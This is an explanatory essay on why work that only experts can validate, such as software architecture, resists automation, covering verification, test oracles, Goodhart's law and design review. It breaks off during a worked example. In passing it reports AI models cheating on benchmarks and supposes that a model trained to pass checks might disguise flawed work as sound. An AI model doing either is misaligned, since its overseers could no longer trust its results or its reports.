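# Work that only experts can validate, and why it resists automation

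## What it means to validate a piece of work

Expert-validated work is work that only someone trained in the field can judge fit for its purpose with reasonable effort and expense, and early enough to act on the judgment. A function that sorts a list doesn't meet this definition, because a programmer can specify what a correctly sorted list looks like, run the function on a few thousand lists and have a second program check the results, all within seconds. A plan for a hospital's records system does meet it, because a plan can't be run. Someone who has built such systems has to read it and work out what would happen if the network dropped during a night shift, or if a new law changed who may open a psychiatric note. Even then, their approval is partly a prediction.

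Many people expect work like the hospital plan to resist automation by artificial intelligence (AI) for longer than work like the sorting function. In *When Code Becomes Abundant*, Kohl and Carro (2026) argue that as AI makes code plentiful, the human ability to decide what software to build, control its architecture and check that it behaves as intended becomes scarce. Ng and Ng, a retired chief executive and his son, offer a general rule in the Hong Kong newspaper *The Standard*. They think a task suits automation when someone can define a good enough result in advance and reliably check for it, provided the risks are limited. When a good result depends on judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance, they think a person should keep the task and use AI to help.

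### Building it right and building the right thing

In engineering, verification establishes that a piece of work meets a stated specification. Validation establishes that it serves its intended purpose, even if nobody wrote that purpose down in full. In 1984 Barry Boehm, an engineer at the American defence contractor TRW, phrased verification as "am I building the product right?" and validation as "am I building the right product?", as quoted in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*. Under the international standard quoted in *Validation (glossary)*, from SEBoK, an online handbook for systems engineers, the system must also achieve its goals "in the intended operational environment". A demonstration in a meeting room therefore can't validate a system meant for use on a hospital ward at three in the morning.

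People use "verification" and "validation" loosely. The National Academies' *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) traces the words to the Latin for "truth" and "to be worth", then notes that practitioners no longer try to separate the two activities. Kohl and Carro likewise use "verification" for both.

The difference matters even for the sorting function. Suppose the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) point out in *claimcheck* that a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this requirement, and could be formally proved to meet it. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input, but proof-checking software cannot catch the omission because it works from the specification alone. Amster and colleagues had 182 cases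 in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, in which the specification did not match the English description of the program, and all 182 passed the checker.

Amster and colleagues then built a tool to find such mismatches. One language model translates the specification back into English without access to the original request, and another compares the two English texts. Averaged over matching and mismatching pairs, the tool gave the right verdict 88 to 93% of the time, depending on the formal language. So AI can already do part of this checking, though the mismatches in the test came from deliberate edits, and real misunderstandings may be harder to spot. The tool also checks only against the English request, which may itself be unclear. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One programmer returns 1,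 2, 3, 4, while another drops every number that occurs twice and returns 1, 3, 4, and only the person who asked can say which they meant.

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, borrow an older piece of notation that makes the problem exact. Let R be what people need, S the written specification, W the assumptions about the surroundings in which the program will run, and P the program. Development succeeds when

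P ⊨ S and S ∧ W ⊨ R

where ⊨ means "guarantees" and ∧ means "and". The program has to guarantee the specification, and the specification together with the assumptions has to guarantee what people need. Tests and proofs bear on P ⊨ S. If the hospital's managers left something out of S, or if W includes a wireless signal that doesn't reach the basement, a flawless proof of P ⊨ S won't save the project. Sion and April leave those failures to human approval beforehand and to evidence from the running system afterwards.

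### Fitness for purpose

Fitness for purpose is how well a result serves its users' needs in the conditions where they will use it. In his 1984 classification, David Garvin called this the user's view of quality and contrasted it with the manufacturer's view, which is conformance to specification.

Software can be built correctly and still fail the people who use it. Boehm (1979), in *Software Engineering*, describes an order-processing project whose programmers followed the best coding methods of the day and produced something less efficient, more error-prone and more frustrating than the manual system it replaced. He also mentions medical information systems so unacceptable to the doctors meant to use them that their owners scrapped them. Boehm concluded that an engineer who turns an arbitrary specification into a correct program has not done the whole job.

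One remedy is to write down more of the work's purpose. Boehm (1983), in *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering*, contrasts vague requirements with testable ones. "Real-time response to status queries" becomes an answer within 2 seconds for one type of query, 10 seconds for another and 2 minutes for a third. Anyone with a stopwatch can then check whether the system meets the requirement. But only someone who understands what users do with the answer could know that 2 seconds was the right limit. An expert still has to make that judgement, but earlier and perhaps only once, which is a real gain.

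### Oracles and proxies

In software testing, an oracle is any procedure for determining whether an output is correct. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) illustrates the idea with a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, the function returns "false". To judge that answer, a tester needs to know independently that 1900 was not a leap year, because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. That rule is short and public, but for most real programs nobody knows the right answers in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of work. Testers call this the oracle problem.

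A partial oracle catches some errors. For example, a tester can check that every year a leap-year function accepts is divisible by 4, but this check would miss the error if the function accepted 1900, which is divisible by 4 but wasn't a leap year. A language model can also serve as an oracle, by writing such checks or by judging the output itself. Mughal and Bilal recommend asking what one would cite to defend that judgment. In just over half of the 83 studies they reviewed, the oracle used no specification, so anyone who challenged the result would have less to cite.

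There may also be no single correct oracle. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) points out that software engineering is partly a social process, so one engineer's or user's idea of correct behaviour may differ from another's. A hospital's nurses and its billing office, for example, could reasonably disagree about how the same screen should work.

Without a good oracle, people use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality they want. The share of tests that a program passes is a proxy for its correctness, and correctness is in turn a proxy for its usefulness. Once people or machines optimise for a proxy, it tends to stop tracking the quality it stood for, which is known as Goodhart's law. Sion and April measure one form of this by hiding some tests from the AI agent that writes the programs. They subtract the probability that its programs pass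 the hidden tests from the probability that they pass the visible ones. A positive difference means that the visible score overstates how well the programs meet the specification, but it doesn't show whether the specification was worth meeting.

### Who can do the checking

A single hospital project contains work for four classes of checker. Some of it is machine-checkable, meaning that a program can check it, as with the code that converts a dose from milligrams to micrograms. Any user can check some of the rest. A patient, for example, knows whether the appointment reminder arrived and made sense.

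Users can sometimes judge work that looks technical if someone puts the question well. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that finds inputs on which several candidate programs disagree and asks the user which output they want. For "find the shared elements from two lists", it might ask whether a number that appears twice in both lists should appear twice in the result. In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used short exercises, but it suggests that some work seems to need an expert only because nobody has found the right question to ask the user.

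Other work needs an expert even when the result looks fine to everyone else. Software architecture is the standard example. In interviews Anthropic (2025) held with its own staff, a security engineer recalled that Claude, the company's AI model, had proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way". It resembled what a talented junior engineer might suggest, and it took experience to see the problem.

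Some work can't be judged until years later. A hospital might choose a format for its records and learn whether the choice was good only when it merges with another hospital after eight years. An expert consulted at the start can only make an informed guess. Most large designs mix the last two kinds of work, so expert approval of them is often provisional.

### Tasks, jobs and two ways of using AI

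A task is a single piece of work with a result, such as drafting the data format. A job is the set of tasks that one person is responsible for. Ng and Ng apply their rule to tasks and warn against applying it to professions. For example, a doctor's appointments and routine billing follow fixed rules, but treatment decisions involve things no guideline fully captures, such as the patient's state of mind.

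A system automates a task when it does the task with little or no human involvement. It assists when a person still does the task, faster or better, and is responsible for the result. How automation affects a job depends on which tasks it takes over. Fortune's *Worried about AI taking your job?* (2026) reports that radiologists and therapists may lose their most time-consuming tasks and gain time with patients, whereas data entry workers and travel agents may be left with only the simpler part of the job.

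The line can fall within a single task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, which include what counts as done, but only 20% of the execution decisions. People with more expertise in the subject, as opposed to skill at coding, tended to get better results. Novices' sessions ended in "verified success" 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for people with intermediate or greater expertise. "Verified" means that the transcript contained signs of success, such as passing tests or a satisfied reply from the user. Anthropic could not observe whether the software later proved useful.

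### How language models learn

A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers first train it on an enormous quantity of text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Formally, the algorithm reduces the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and much of what experts have written down, including design reviews. It also learns what is likely to appear in a text. Lahiri calls code from such models "plausible by construction", and a plausible plan for a records system can still be a bad one.

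Developers then train the model further, and one of the main methods is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They give the model tasks with an automatic check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a programming exercise with tests. The model attempts each task several times, and the algorithm makes the attempts that pass more probable in future. In a common version, an attempt scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score. If two attempts out of eight pass, the average is 0.25, so each passing attempt counts for +0.75 and each failing one for −0.25. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. No person reads the attempts, so developers can run the procedure at a huge scale. The rewards are "verifiable" in Boehm's narrow sense, because the check compares the attempt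 with a stated standard. Any flaw in that standard also affects the training.

### The claim, premise by premise

With these terms in place, the argument for resistance to automation runs as follows.

1. People hand work over fully only when they can accept the results without redoing the work.
2. For some work, only an expert can decide whether to accept a result.
3. That expert judgement is scarce, slow and itself hard to automate.
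4. Therefore such work resists automation.

Premise 1 fits what engineers report. When Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work to Claude. They handed over what they could check easily and mostly kept design for themselves. But they were using models that are now well out of date, and they described the boundary as moving. The premise also needs a generous reading of "accept", because people do accept work they can't assess when they trust a track record. One engineer compared using Claude to using Google Maps, at first only on unfamiliar routes and eventually on the daily commute, without checking the alternatives. A track record requires past results whose quality somebody could eventually see, and a hospital doesn't commission records systems often enough to build one up by itself.

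Few people would deny premise 2 outright, though TiCoder is a reason to think that it covers less work than it seems to.

Most of the dispute is over premise 3. Expert judgement may be scarce and slow today, but a model could still learn to supply it. If an AI judge assessed hospital plans as well as an experienced architect does, the conclusion would fail even if premises 1 and 2 were true, because the required expert would no longer have to be a person. Premise 3 also assumes that the experts' judgement is good enough to be worth waiting for.

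The argument has one version about training and another about use. In the training version, developers have no cheap way to identify and reward good plans, so models improve more slowly at planning than at sorting lists. In the version about use, the hospital has to pay someone to check the plan however good it is, and that cost limits what automation can save. Either version could be true without the other. A model might learn to design excellent systems from text alone, and the hospital would still have to pay as much to check them. Conversely, a patient can tell at once whether a letter from the hospital makes sense, even if developers have no reliable program for scoring a million such letters.

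## What makes work easy or hard to check

Both versions of the argument depend on how hard a piece of work is to check. Work can be hard to check for at least six reasons, and fixing one often doesn't help with the others. People may not agree on what a right answer would be, or the answer may take years to appear. The check may be expensive, or only a handful of people may be able to do it. It may give a different result each time, or it may consistently measure the wrong thing.

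### Six difficulties

In August 2006, 424 astronomers meeting in Prague voted that Pluto should no longer count as a planet. Rahul Matthan, a lawyer who writes a column for the Indian newspaper Mint, uses the vote to illustrate a question whose only answer is the one experts agree on. No observation could have shown that the astronomers were wrong, because they were deciding how to use a word.

Delay can make work hard to check even when people agree completely on what result they are waiting for. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei gave the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli. Anyone can propose it in a sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people in general would take years.

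The time a check takes is also separate from the expertise it requires. Checking every fact in a long essay is slow, but most careful people could do it. By contrast, OpenAI's 2026 proof that Landau-Siegel zeros do not exist, which settled a question in number theory that had been open for decades, was 8 pages long, and mathematicians soon cut it to 5. An expert can read it in a few hours, according to 新智元's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), a Chinese news report, but almost nobody else can check it at all. In security, even the inventor of a system may not know enough to check it. Wong (2015), in *The story behind Schneier's law*, discusses the saying that anyone can invent a security system so clever that they can't think how to break it. The inventor's failure to break it is therefore very weak evidence that it is secure, and a useful check requires a more skilled attacker.

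Noise and poor tracking look the same in any single result, but only noise goes away with repetition. Suppose a check gives a piece of work the score

m = q + b + e

where q is the quality people want, b is a constant error from measuring the wrong thing, and e is random error that averages out to zero. If n independent checks each have a random error of typical size s, their average has a random error of about s/√n. A hundred checks therefore reduce a random error of 10 points to 1 point, and they leave b exactly as it was. One patient's recovery is a noisy check on a treatment, because patients get better or worse for many other reasons. A trial with thousands of patients deals with that.

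Repeating a faulty test doesn't help. AI developers used to measure programming ability with SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems with automatic tests. Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy* recounts that in February 2026 OpenAI, which had curated the set, reported serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the problems it had audited. Rerunning the tests would have produced the same verdicts. Cheating can make b very large. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated the length of task, in human working hours, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts to cheat as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

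### Wei's five criteria

Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to verify, using "verify" for any kind of checking:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. A check takes only a few seconds.
3. Many checks can run at the same time.
4. The result of the check corresponds closely to the quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions, instead of only passing or failing them.

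Finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven hexagons of a given size meets all five. A program can instantly confirm that the eleven fit and rank every attempt by the size of the outer hexagon. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions and keeps improving the ones that score best, has worked on problems like this.

Wei chose the criteria because he thinks they determine how easily AI can learn a task. One of them, being able to run many checks at once, matters a great deal to a developer who has to score millions of attempts, but hardly at all to a hospital buying one records system. The list leaves out expertise, presumably because an automatic check needs none. His fourth criterion, "low noise", combines random error with measuring the wrong thing. It is better to keep these separate when deciding whether to trust a check, because more data reduces only the random error.

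Wei uses the term "asymmetry of verification" for the difference in effort between solving a problem and checking the solution. A sudoku takes a while to solve and moments to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Checking all the claims in an essay often takes longer than writing them. Wei also says that a team of engineers may need years to write the code for a site like Instagram, whereas any layperson can quickly see whether the site works. A layperson can see whether photographs load, but not whether the site leaks passwords or will survive ten times as many visitors.

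How hard work is to check depends partly on what information the checker has, and people can prepare that in advance. Marking a mathematics competition is trivial with an answer key, but Kim points out in *Rethinking Verifiability* that checking a bare answer without one is almost as hard as working it out. Kim calls an answer key privileged information, meaning that somebody has to supply it and the checker may have no way to produce it. A written derivation or a critique is auxiliary information, which someone can generate from the problem and the solution. A checker with unlimited time would gain nothing from a critique, because any flaw it describes was already in the solution, but it might greatly help a checker who has only an afternoon.

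### Whether checking is easier than doing

Many people believe that checking work is generally easier than doing it, and mathematics supplies good examples. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, Cook (2024) mentions encryption, where confirming the right key takes a split second but finding it is practically impossible. He also cites differential equations, where anyone can check a solution by substituting it into the equation, however it was found. Cook concludes that an unreliable AI system is acceptable where checking its answers is far easier than producing them.

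Computer scientists don't know whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. This is the question of whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and NP is the class for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution that quickly. Kurt Gödel raised a related possibility in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, described in 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). He wrote that if a machine could find a proof of length n in roughly n or n² steps, mathematicians could leave their yes-or-no questions entirely to machines.

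Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released, hours apart, AI proofs of an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP. Researchers have regarded that as a "warmup" for the main question since the late 1970s, according to Scott Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). A month earlier OpenAI had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes as a limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a specific problem. So finding solutions may be somewhat easier, relative to checking them, than most researchers had assumed.

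Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not show that checking is easier in general, because NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. A proof would show only that some of these problems are hard to solve. Making something can also be easier than checking it. A programmer can easily write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a single word, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine for every program whether it will stop. Similarly, a computer can instantly multiply two 300-digit primes, but someone who receives only the product has no practical way to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors.

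The check is trivial again, however, if the producer supplies the two primes along with the product. A buyer can insist on information like this, and can also reject borderline cases. Someone who orders a pile of sand more than six inches high and gets one that measures 6.0000001 inches doesn't need a surveyor, because they can ask for a taller pile. Likewise, someone who wants a program that stops can send back any program that doesn't obviously stop. The theoretical examples show only that it is hard to check every conceivable piece of work, which nobody who delegates a task has to do.

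Sending work back is a good policy when the producer is honest. A dishonest producer will try to make flawed work look obviously fine, and an AI system whose training rewarded it for passing checks might do the same. The checker then has to rule out every possible flaw, because the producer needs to hide only one. For example, writing a secure program may well be easier than confirming that someone else's is secure.

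A partial solution is to have a third party look for flaws. Finding a weakness in a program can take weeks, but once someone has described it, others can check it by trying the attack. Such a description is auxiliary information in Kim's sense, and one AI system could produce it about another's work. But confirming and repairing some flaws does not show that none remain, and a repair may introduce a new one.

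I would put the crux in what the checker needs to know.

An employer who delegates ordinary work needs a fair chance of catching bad work, as auditors have with fraud, and can tolerate rejecting some good work that is hard to follow. Someone who must be sure that work has no hidden flaw needs much more reliable checks. A hospital can use the first standard for patient letters but needs the second for the security of its records. In design work, accepting only what is obviously sound may mean rejecting the better plan because its merits are hard to see.

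In *Limits of Truth*, Pesce (2026) argues that checking work will remain easier than producing it however far AI surpasses people, because a proof checker works the same way no matter who or what wrote the proof. This is right about formal proofs, but the product of two primes is a reason not to extend the claim to all work. Pesce adds that people may lose the ability to judge whether a result was worth wanting, a judgement that makes up most of validation.

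### Four ways to settle an answer

In *The Absorption Frontier* (2026), a paper for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, Matthan argued that the reliability of AI depends on how far people can verify its output. In his Mint column, he distinguishes four domains. In deterministic domains, such as code, a result either works or doesn't. In empirical domains, the truth comes out long after the decision, as when a borrower repays a loan or defaults. In consensus domains, the truth is whatever qualified experts agree on, such as whether Pluto is a planet. In adversarial domains, such as negotiation, the outcome depends on how another party responds.

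Matthan expects AI to keep improving in deterministic and empirical domains, and to struggle in the other two because no right answer exists until people reach one. He acknowledges that a model built in 2017 predicted the outcomes of US Supreme Court cases with over 70% accuracy, but replies that the judges still decide. That is true, but it concerns authority more than checking. Once the court has ruled, a developer can score the prediction as easily as a prediction about a loan.

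His example of negotiation has a similar weakness. He says that lawyers keep going back to their clients for instructions, and that an AI negotiator would have to do the same. If so, the lawyer may still be easier to replace than the client.

The typology helps identify where an answer will come from, but it sorts work mainly by agreement and delay rather than by cost or expertise. One project can also fall into all four domains. The hospital's dose converter is deterministic, and whether the new system reduces medication errors is empirical. Whether its screens meet professional standards is partly a matter of consensus, and its price is negotiated.

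### Difficulty, tacit skill, taste and stakes

How hard work is to do doesn't determine how hard it is to check. The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers thin out, went unproved for 167 years. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved it and rewrote the argument for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the Lean community has confirmed the proof. Alpöge said he was not yet expert in the parts that Claude had worked out, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. So a check can succeed even when the person who submitted the work doesn't fully understand it. The bison diet, by contrast, takes no effort to invent but years to test.

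Work can be tacit, meaning that it depends on knowledge people have but can't fully put into words, and still be easy to check. The philosopher Michael Polanyi made the idea of tacit knowledge famous. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025), which rates tasks by how many digital examples of them exist, gives its lowest rating to adjusting industrial machinery by feel and sound. A mechanic may be unable to explain how they do it, yet a gauge can show whether the machine now runs within its limits. Conversely, a company's plan to enter a new market may be written out in full and still be very hard to assess.

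Matters of taste can also be easy to check. A hospital can ask a patient whether a letter seemed unkind, and the patient needs no training to answer. No one can check in time whether a nuclear waste store will leak within ten thousand years, though that is a question of fact.

Higher stakes make people want more checking, but they don make any particular check harder. A mistake in converting milligrams to micrograms can kill someone, but a program can check the conversion instantly. Checking an essay on the history of a village could take weeks in the archives, though an error in it may harm nobody.

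### A rival explanation

Some researchers think work can resist automation for reasons other than the difficulty of checking it. Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, argues that some work done entirely on computers resists automation because it is closely tied to institutions, relationships and contested values. The leading example is a treatment plan for a 72-year-old with advanced lung cancer and two other illnesses, whose family disagrees about how aggressive the treatment should be. The oncologist and an AI system have the same scans to work from.

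Li divides "metis", a Greek word for practical knowledge of a particular situation, into two kinds. Operational metis is familiarity with a particular system, such as knowing how a certain database fails under load, and Li expects AI to learn it gradually. Constitutive metis is knowledge that would be lost if it were written down. For example, a patient who has never spoken about "quality of life" may work out what it means to them only while talking with the doctor, so no record of it exists for a model to learn from.

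Li names five characteristics of tasks that need this second sort of knowledge, and gives each one an example in which it occurs alone:

- Irreversible consequences, as in a single keystroke that executes a $500 million trade.
- Relationships between people, as when a leadership team has to agree on its organisation's culture.
- Rules that don't determine their own application, such as a grant's demand for "reasonable progress".
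- Opponents who adapt, such as spammers on a hobbyists' forum.
- A named person's responsibility, as when someone signs a routine tax return under penalty of perjury.

The most resistant tasks, Li says, have at least three of the five.

This theory and the one about checking disagree about tax returns. If a routine return is easy to check, the checking theory implies that little prevents its automation, whereas Li's theory implies that the legal requirement for a person to answer for it is still an obstacle. Both seem partly right. Li accepts that AI has largely taken over simple tax preparation, so a person who is required to sign for a task can remain responsible for it without doing the work.

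The two theories also disagree about system design, but in the opposite direction. Li counts code generation among the tasks AI handles well and treats knowledge of a particular production system as operational metis. That suggests AI will acquire an architect's knowledge of a system over time, whereas the theory based on checking predicts that AI will struggle with design for as long as nobody can easily tell a good design from a bad one.

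The boundaries between Li's categories are unclear. Li uses email spam as a standard example of work AI does natively, but treats forum spam as the pure case of an adversary that AI can't permanently beat. Li also relies more on social theory than on tests of current systems. A patient's wishes take shape in conversation, but that doesn't show that the other speaker has to be human. Li supports that step with a philosophical claim that AI cannot be sincere.

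The two explanations also overlap. Li objects to having a person approve an AI system's recommendations because reviewers tend to accept them uncritically and because properly reviewing a treatment plan would mean making the whole judgement again. In Wei's terms, the plan takes about as much effort to check as to make.

### Eight pieces of work, taken apart

In most professional work, a machine can check some parts but not others. The table lists work roughly from easiest to hardest to check.

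| Work | Is there an agreed right answer? | When does it appear? | What a machine can check | What needs an expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | Yes | At once | Everything | Nothing |
| Machine-checked proof | Yes, for a given formal statement | When the checker finishes | Every step of the reasoning | Whether the formal statement means the original question, and whether the result matters |
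| Tax return | Mostly | Months or years later, if there is an audit | Arithmetic, missing forms, mismatches with an employer's records | How the rules apply to an unusual transaction |
| Legal memo | Partly | When a court rules, which may be never | Whether the cited cases exist and the quotations are accurate | Whether the cases support the argument, and what the memo leaves out |
| Structural calculations | Largely, through building codes | Over decades, or in the first big storm | Arithmetic, and stresses against the code's limits | Whether the model and its loads match the real building and ground |
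| Treatment plan | Partly, since patients want different things | Weeks to years later, with much noise | Doses, allergies, known drug interactions | Which risks are worth taking for this patient |
| Research agenda | No | Years later | Budget totals, whether the cited work exists | Which questions are worth the effort |
| Company strategy | No | Years later, with no view of the alternative | Arithmetic in the forecasts | Whether the assumptions about customers and rivals are sound |

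Machine-checked proofs can leave experts only a small part to check, but the whole result still depends on that part. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026 with Lean proofs. The proofs came to 20.6 megabytes. The formal statements, which somebody has to compare with the original questions, came to 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. But those statements contained 218 definitions written for these results instead of ones the community had already examined. One statement, about a conjecture by Alain Connes, was only 223 lines long, but checking it required a specialist in that branch of algebra who could also read Lean. Four weeks after publication, people were still arguing about it.

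A formal proof can also differ from the paper that goes with it. Hindustan Times reports that in October 2026 a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean code for OpenAI's solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, did not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

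Kallel and El Louadi argue that no machine could ever take over the comparison between question and statement. To compare them mechanically, someone would first have to formalize the question, then ask whether the formal version was faithful, and so on until a person simply judged that it was. The argument shows that a formal proof can't make this comparison, but not that a human must, since a language model can also read an informal question. The tool that Amster and colleagues built to compare specifications with English descriptions does so with moderate success.

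Further down the table, the checks a machine can do reveal less about the quality of the work. In *Mata v. Avianca*, which Li discusses, American lawyers filed a brief in 2023 containing cases that an AI system had invented. A search of a legal database would have caught the invented cases, but it would not show that a real case had been misread. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a much older system, had a comparable problem. Doctors at some hospitals rejected up to half of its recommendations, by Li's account because it had overlooked factors such as a patient's other illnesses or which drugs were available locally.

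Structural calculations are easier to check than you would expect given how long a flaw can take to show, because building codes turn decades of experience with collapses into limits that software can apply. Company strategy has no equivalent of these codes. A company follows one strategy at a time and never learns what another would have earned, so when a strategy fails, nobody can average over repeated trials to tell whether it was a bad strategy or a good one that had bad luck.

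These rows describe kinds of work rather than whole occupations. An accountant, for example, prepares routine returns and also argues about unusual transactions. The exposure index likewise scores individual tasks. For digital examples, it gives its top rating to debugging code and a middle rating to working with system architects to understand what a business needs, though the same software developer may do both in a morning.

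Even a single task is often too large a unit to classify as easy or hard to check. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that documents will come with a checklist showing which properties language models have verified, such as accurate facts, consistent logic, a new main idea and readable writing. These properties differ a good deal in how easy they are to check. Kim similarly suggests that AI agents could split a problem that is hard to check into smaller ones that each have a reliable check.

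Splitting work up this way leaves the expert less to check, but the whole can still be wrong even if every part passes. A legal memo can cite only real cases, quote them accurately and contain no contradictions, yet still reach the wrong conclusion because it omits the ruling that decides the dispute.

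## Why system design needs an expert's assessment

Like that legal memo, a software system can be badly arranged even when every part passes its tests. A software architect designs the arrangement by deciding which components the system will have, what each one does and how they connect. In the hospital, the architect might have to decide whether the pharmacy keeps its own copy of the patient list or checks the central records every time. With its own copy, the pharmacy can keep dispensing when the network drops, but its list may come to differ from the central records on who is allergic to penicillin.

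Most decisions like this trade one quality attribute against another. A quality attribute is a property of a system beyond what it computes, such as speed, security, ease of change or availability (the share of time it works). Kazman, Klein and Clements (2000), in *ATAM*, a report from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, write that these decisions have the most far-reaching consequences and are the hardest to change later. They also admit that engineers don't understand quality attributes well, because the meaning of "secure" or "high performance" varies between systems and between people.

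### What a test run leaves open

A test can show that the pharmacy's list opens in half a second, but not that the hospital was right to have a second list. Two competent architects could choose differently and both hospitals could run well, so there is no single correct design to compare theirs with.

The purpose of a design is also partly unstated. Christopher Alexander, an architect of buildings, focused on this problem in his 1964 book *Notes on the Synthesis of Form*. He described design as the search for a fit between the form a designer makes and the context it has to suit. A review called *Notes on Notes on the Synthesis of Form* gives the example of a kettle, where the kettle is the form and people wanting hot water at home are the context. You only really know whether the kettle works when you see the two together, because the context is too large to write down in advance.

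Alexander still hoped to make fit something a designer could calculate. In the summary by Nemo's Library, *“Notes on the Synthesis of Form” by Christopher Alexander* (2009), each potential misfit becomes a variable that equals 1 if the misfit occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A form with n potential misfits fits its context when

x₁ = x₂ = … = xₙ = 0

If someone could complete such a list for a records system, and a program could evaluate each variable, the hospital would need an expert only to write the list. Alexander tried the method on an Indian village of 600 people. He listed 141 variables and about 1,400 interactions between them, so roughly one pair in seven affected each other. One variable was whether the village used its fertile land to best advantage, which someone who knows farming has to judge.

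Steadman raised a more basic objection in his 1979 book *The Evolution of Designs*, which is that a designer can't imagine a misfit without already having a fairly clear idea of the form. Nobody would add "the two patient lists disagree about an allergy" to the checklist until somebody had proposed two lists. The checklist therefore has to grow along with the design, so a hospital can't commission it beforehand and hand it to a machine.

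Time also makes a design hard to assess. In 1973 the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber described what they called "wicked" problems, such as deciding where a motorway should go. Unlike someone solving a chess puzzle, a planner can't tell when the problem is solved, and stops when the time, money or patience runs out. No test of the plan is final, because its consequences continue for years and a late one may outweigh all the earlier ones. The planner also can't go back and try another route, because the first motorway has already changed the city.

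Software is easier to undo than a motorway, which a city is more or less stuck with. A hospital can drop its second patient list after a year. But, like a company that has chosen a strategy, the hospital will never learn how the alternative would have turned out.

In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, gave a reason to expect system design to remain difficult even with better tools. He separated the accidental difficulties of software, such as expressing an idea in a programming language, from the essential ones, which lie in the interlocking ideas themselves. If accidental work takes up a share *a* of all effort, eliminating it speeds up a project by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*), so a tenfold gain requires *a* to be at least 0.9. Brooks doubted that it was that high. He added that clients can't completely specify a modern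 software product until they have tried some versions of it.

Sirqueira and Faciroli (2026) apply this argument to AI in *The Specification Paradox*. They think that as AI gets better at writing software, the result will depend more on good specifications written by people. Brooks's arithmetic supports part of this, because once AI writes the code, most of the remaining work is deciding what the code should do. But it doesn't show that people have to make those decisions. Sirqueira and Faciroli say that language models don't negotiate requirements or resolve conflicts between users, but a model can at least be used to ask users what they want, as in TiCoder. They also cite an experiment on regulatory compliance in which GPT-4's accuracy rose from about 41% to 81% when it received whole paragraphs instead of isolated sentences, so some apparent failures of judgement may be due to missing context.

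### An expert review on one example

Architects have methods for assessing a design before anyone builds it. One of the best known is the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method (ATAM), which Kazman and colleagues developed. It brings the architect together with the people who will use, maintain, test and pay for the system. In their teaching slides, Bass, Clements and Kazman say to expect 12 to 15 of these stakeholders, in addition to the reviewers, for a large system that a company depends on.

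A hypothetical company handles card payments for online shops. It processes 100 payments a second on average and 600 at peak, and each minute of outage costs it $2,000. It has 12 engineers and plans to have 40 in two years. It could build one program with one database, or five separate services that each have their own database and send each other messages. The five services would handle checkout, fraud detection, card charges, accounting and receipts.

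In the first three of ATAM's nine steps, the reviewers explain the method, a manager explains what the business needs, and the architect explains the proposed design. Here the manager might say that the business loses customers when the system is down and gains them when it adds payment methods. In step 4 the architect names the general approaches in the design, such as giving each service its own database, but doesn't defend them yet.

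In step 5 the group builds a "utility tree". It divides the usefulness of the system into quality attributes, then divides each attribute into scenarios, which state an event and a response that somebody could observe. Then it ranks them. The payments company might put these at the top:

- When payments arrive at 600 a second, the system answers each one within 500 milliseconds.
- Over a year of ordinary machine failures, customers lose less than 300 minutes of service.
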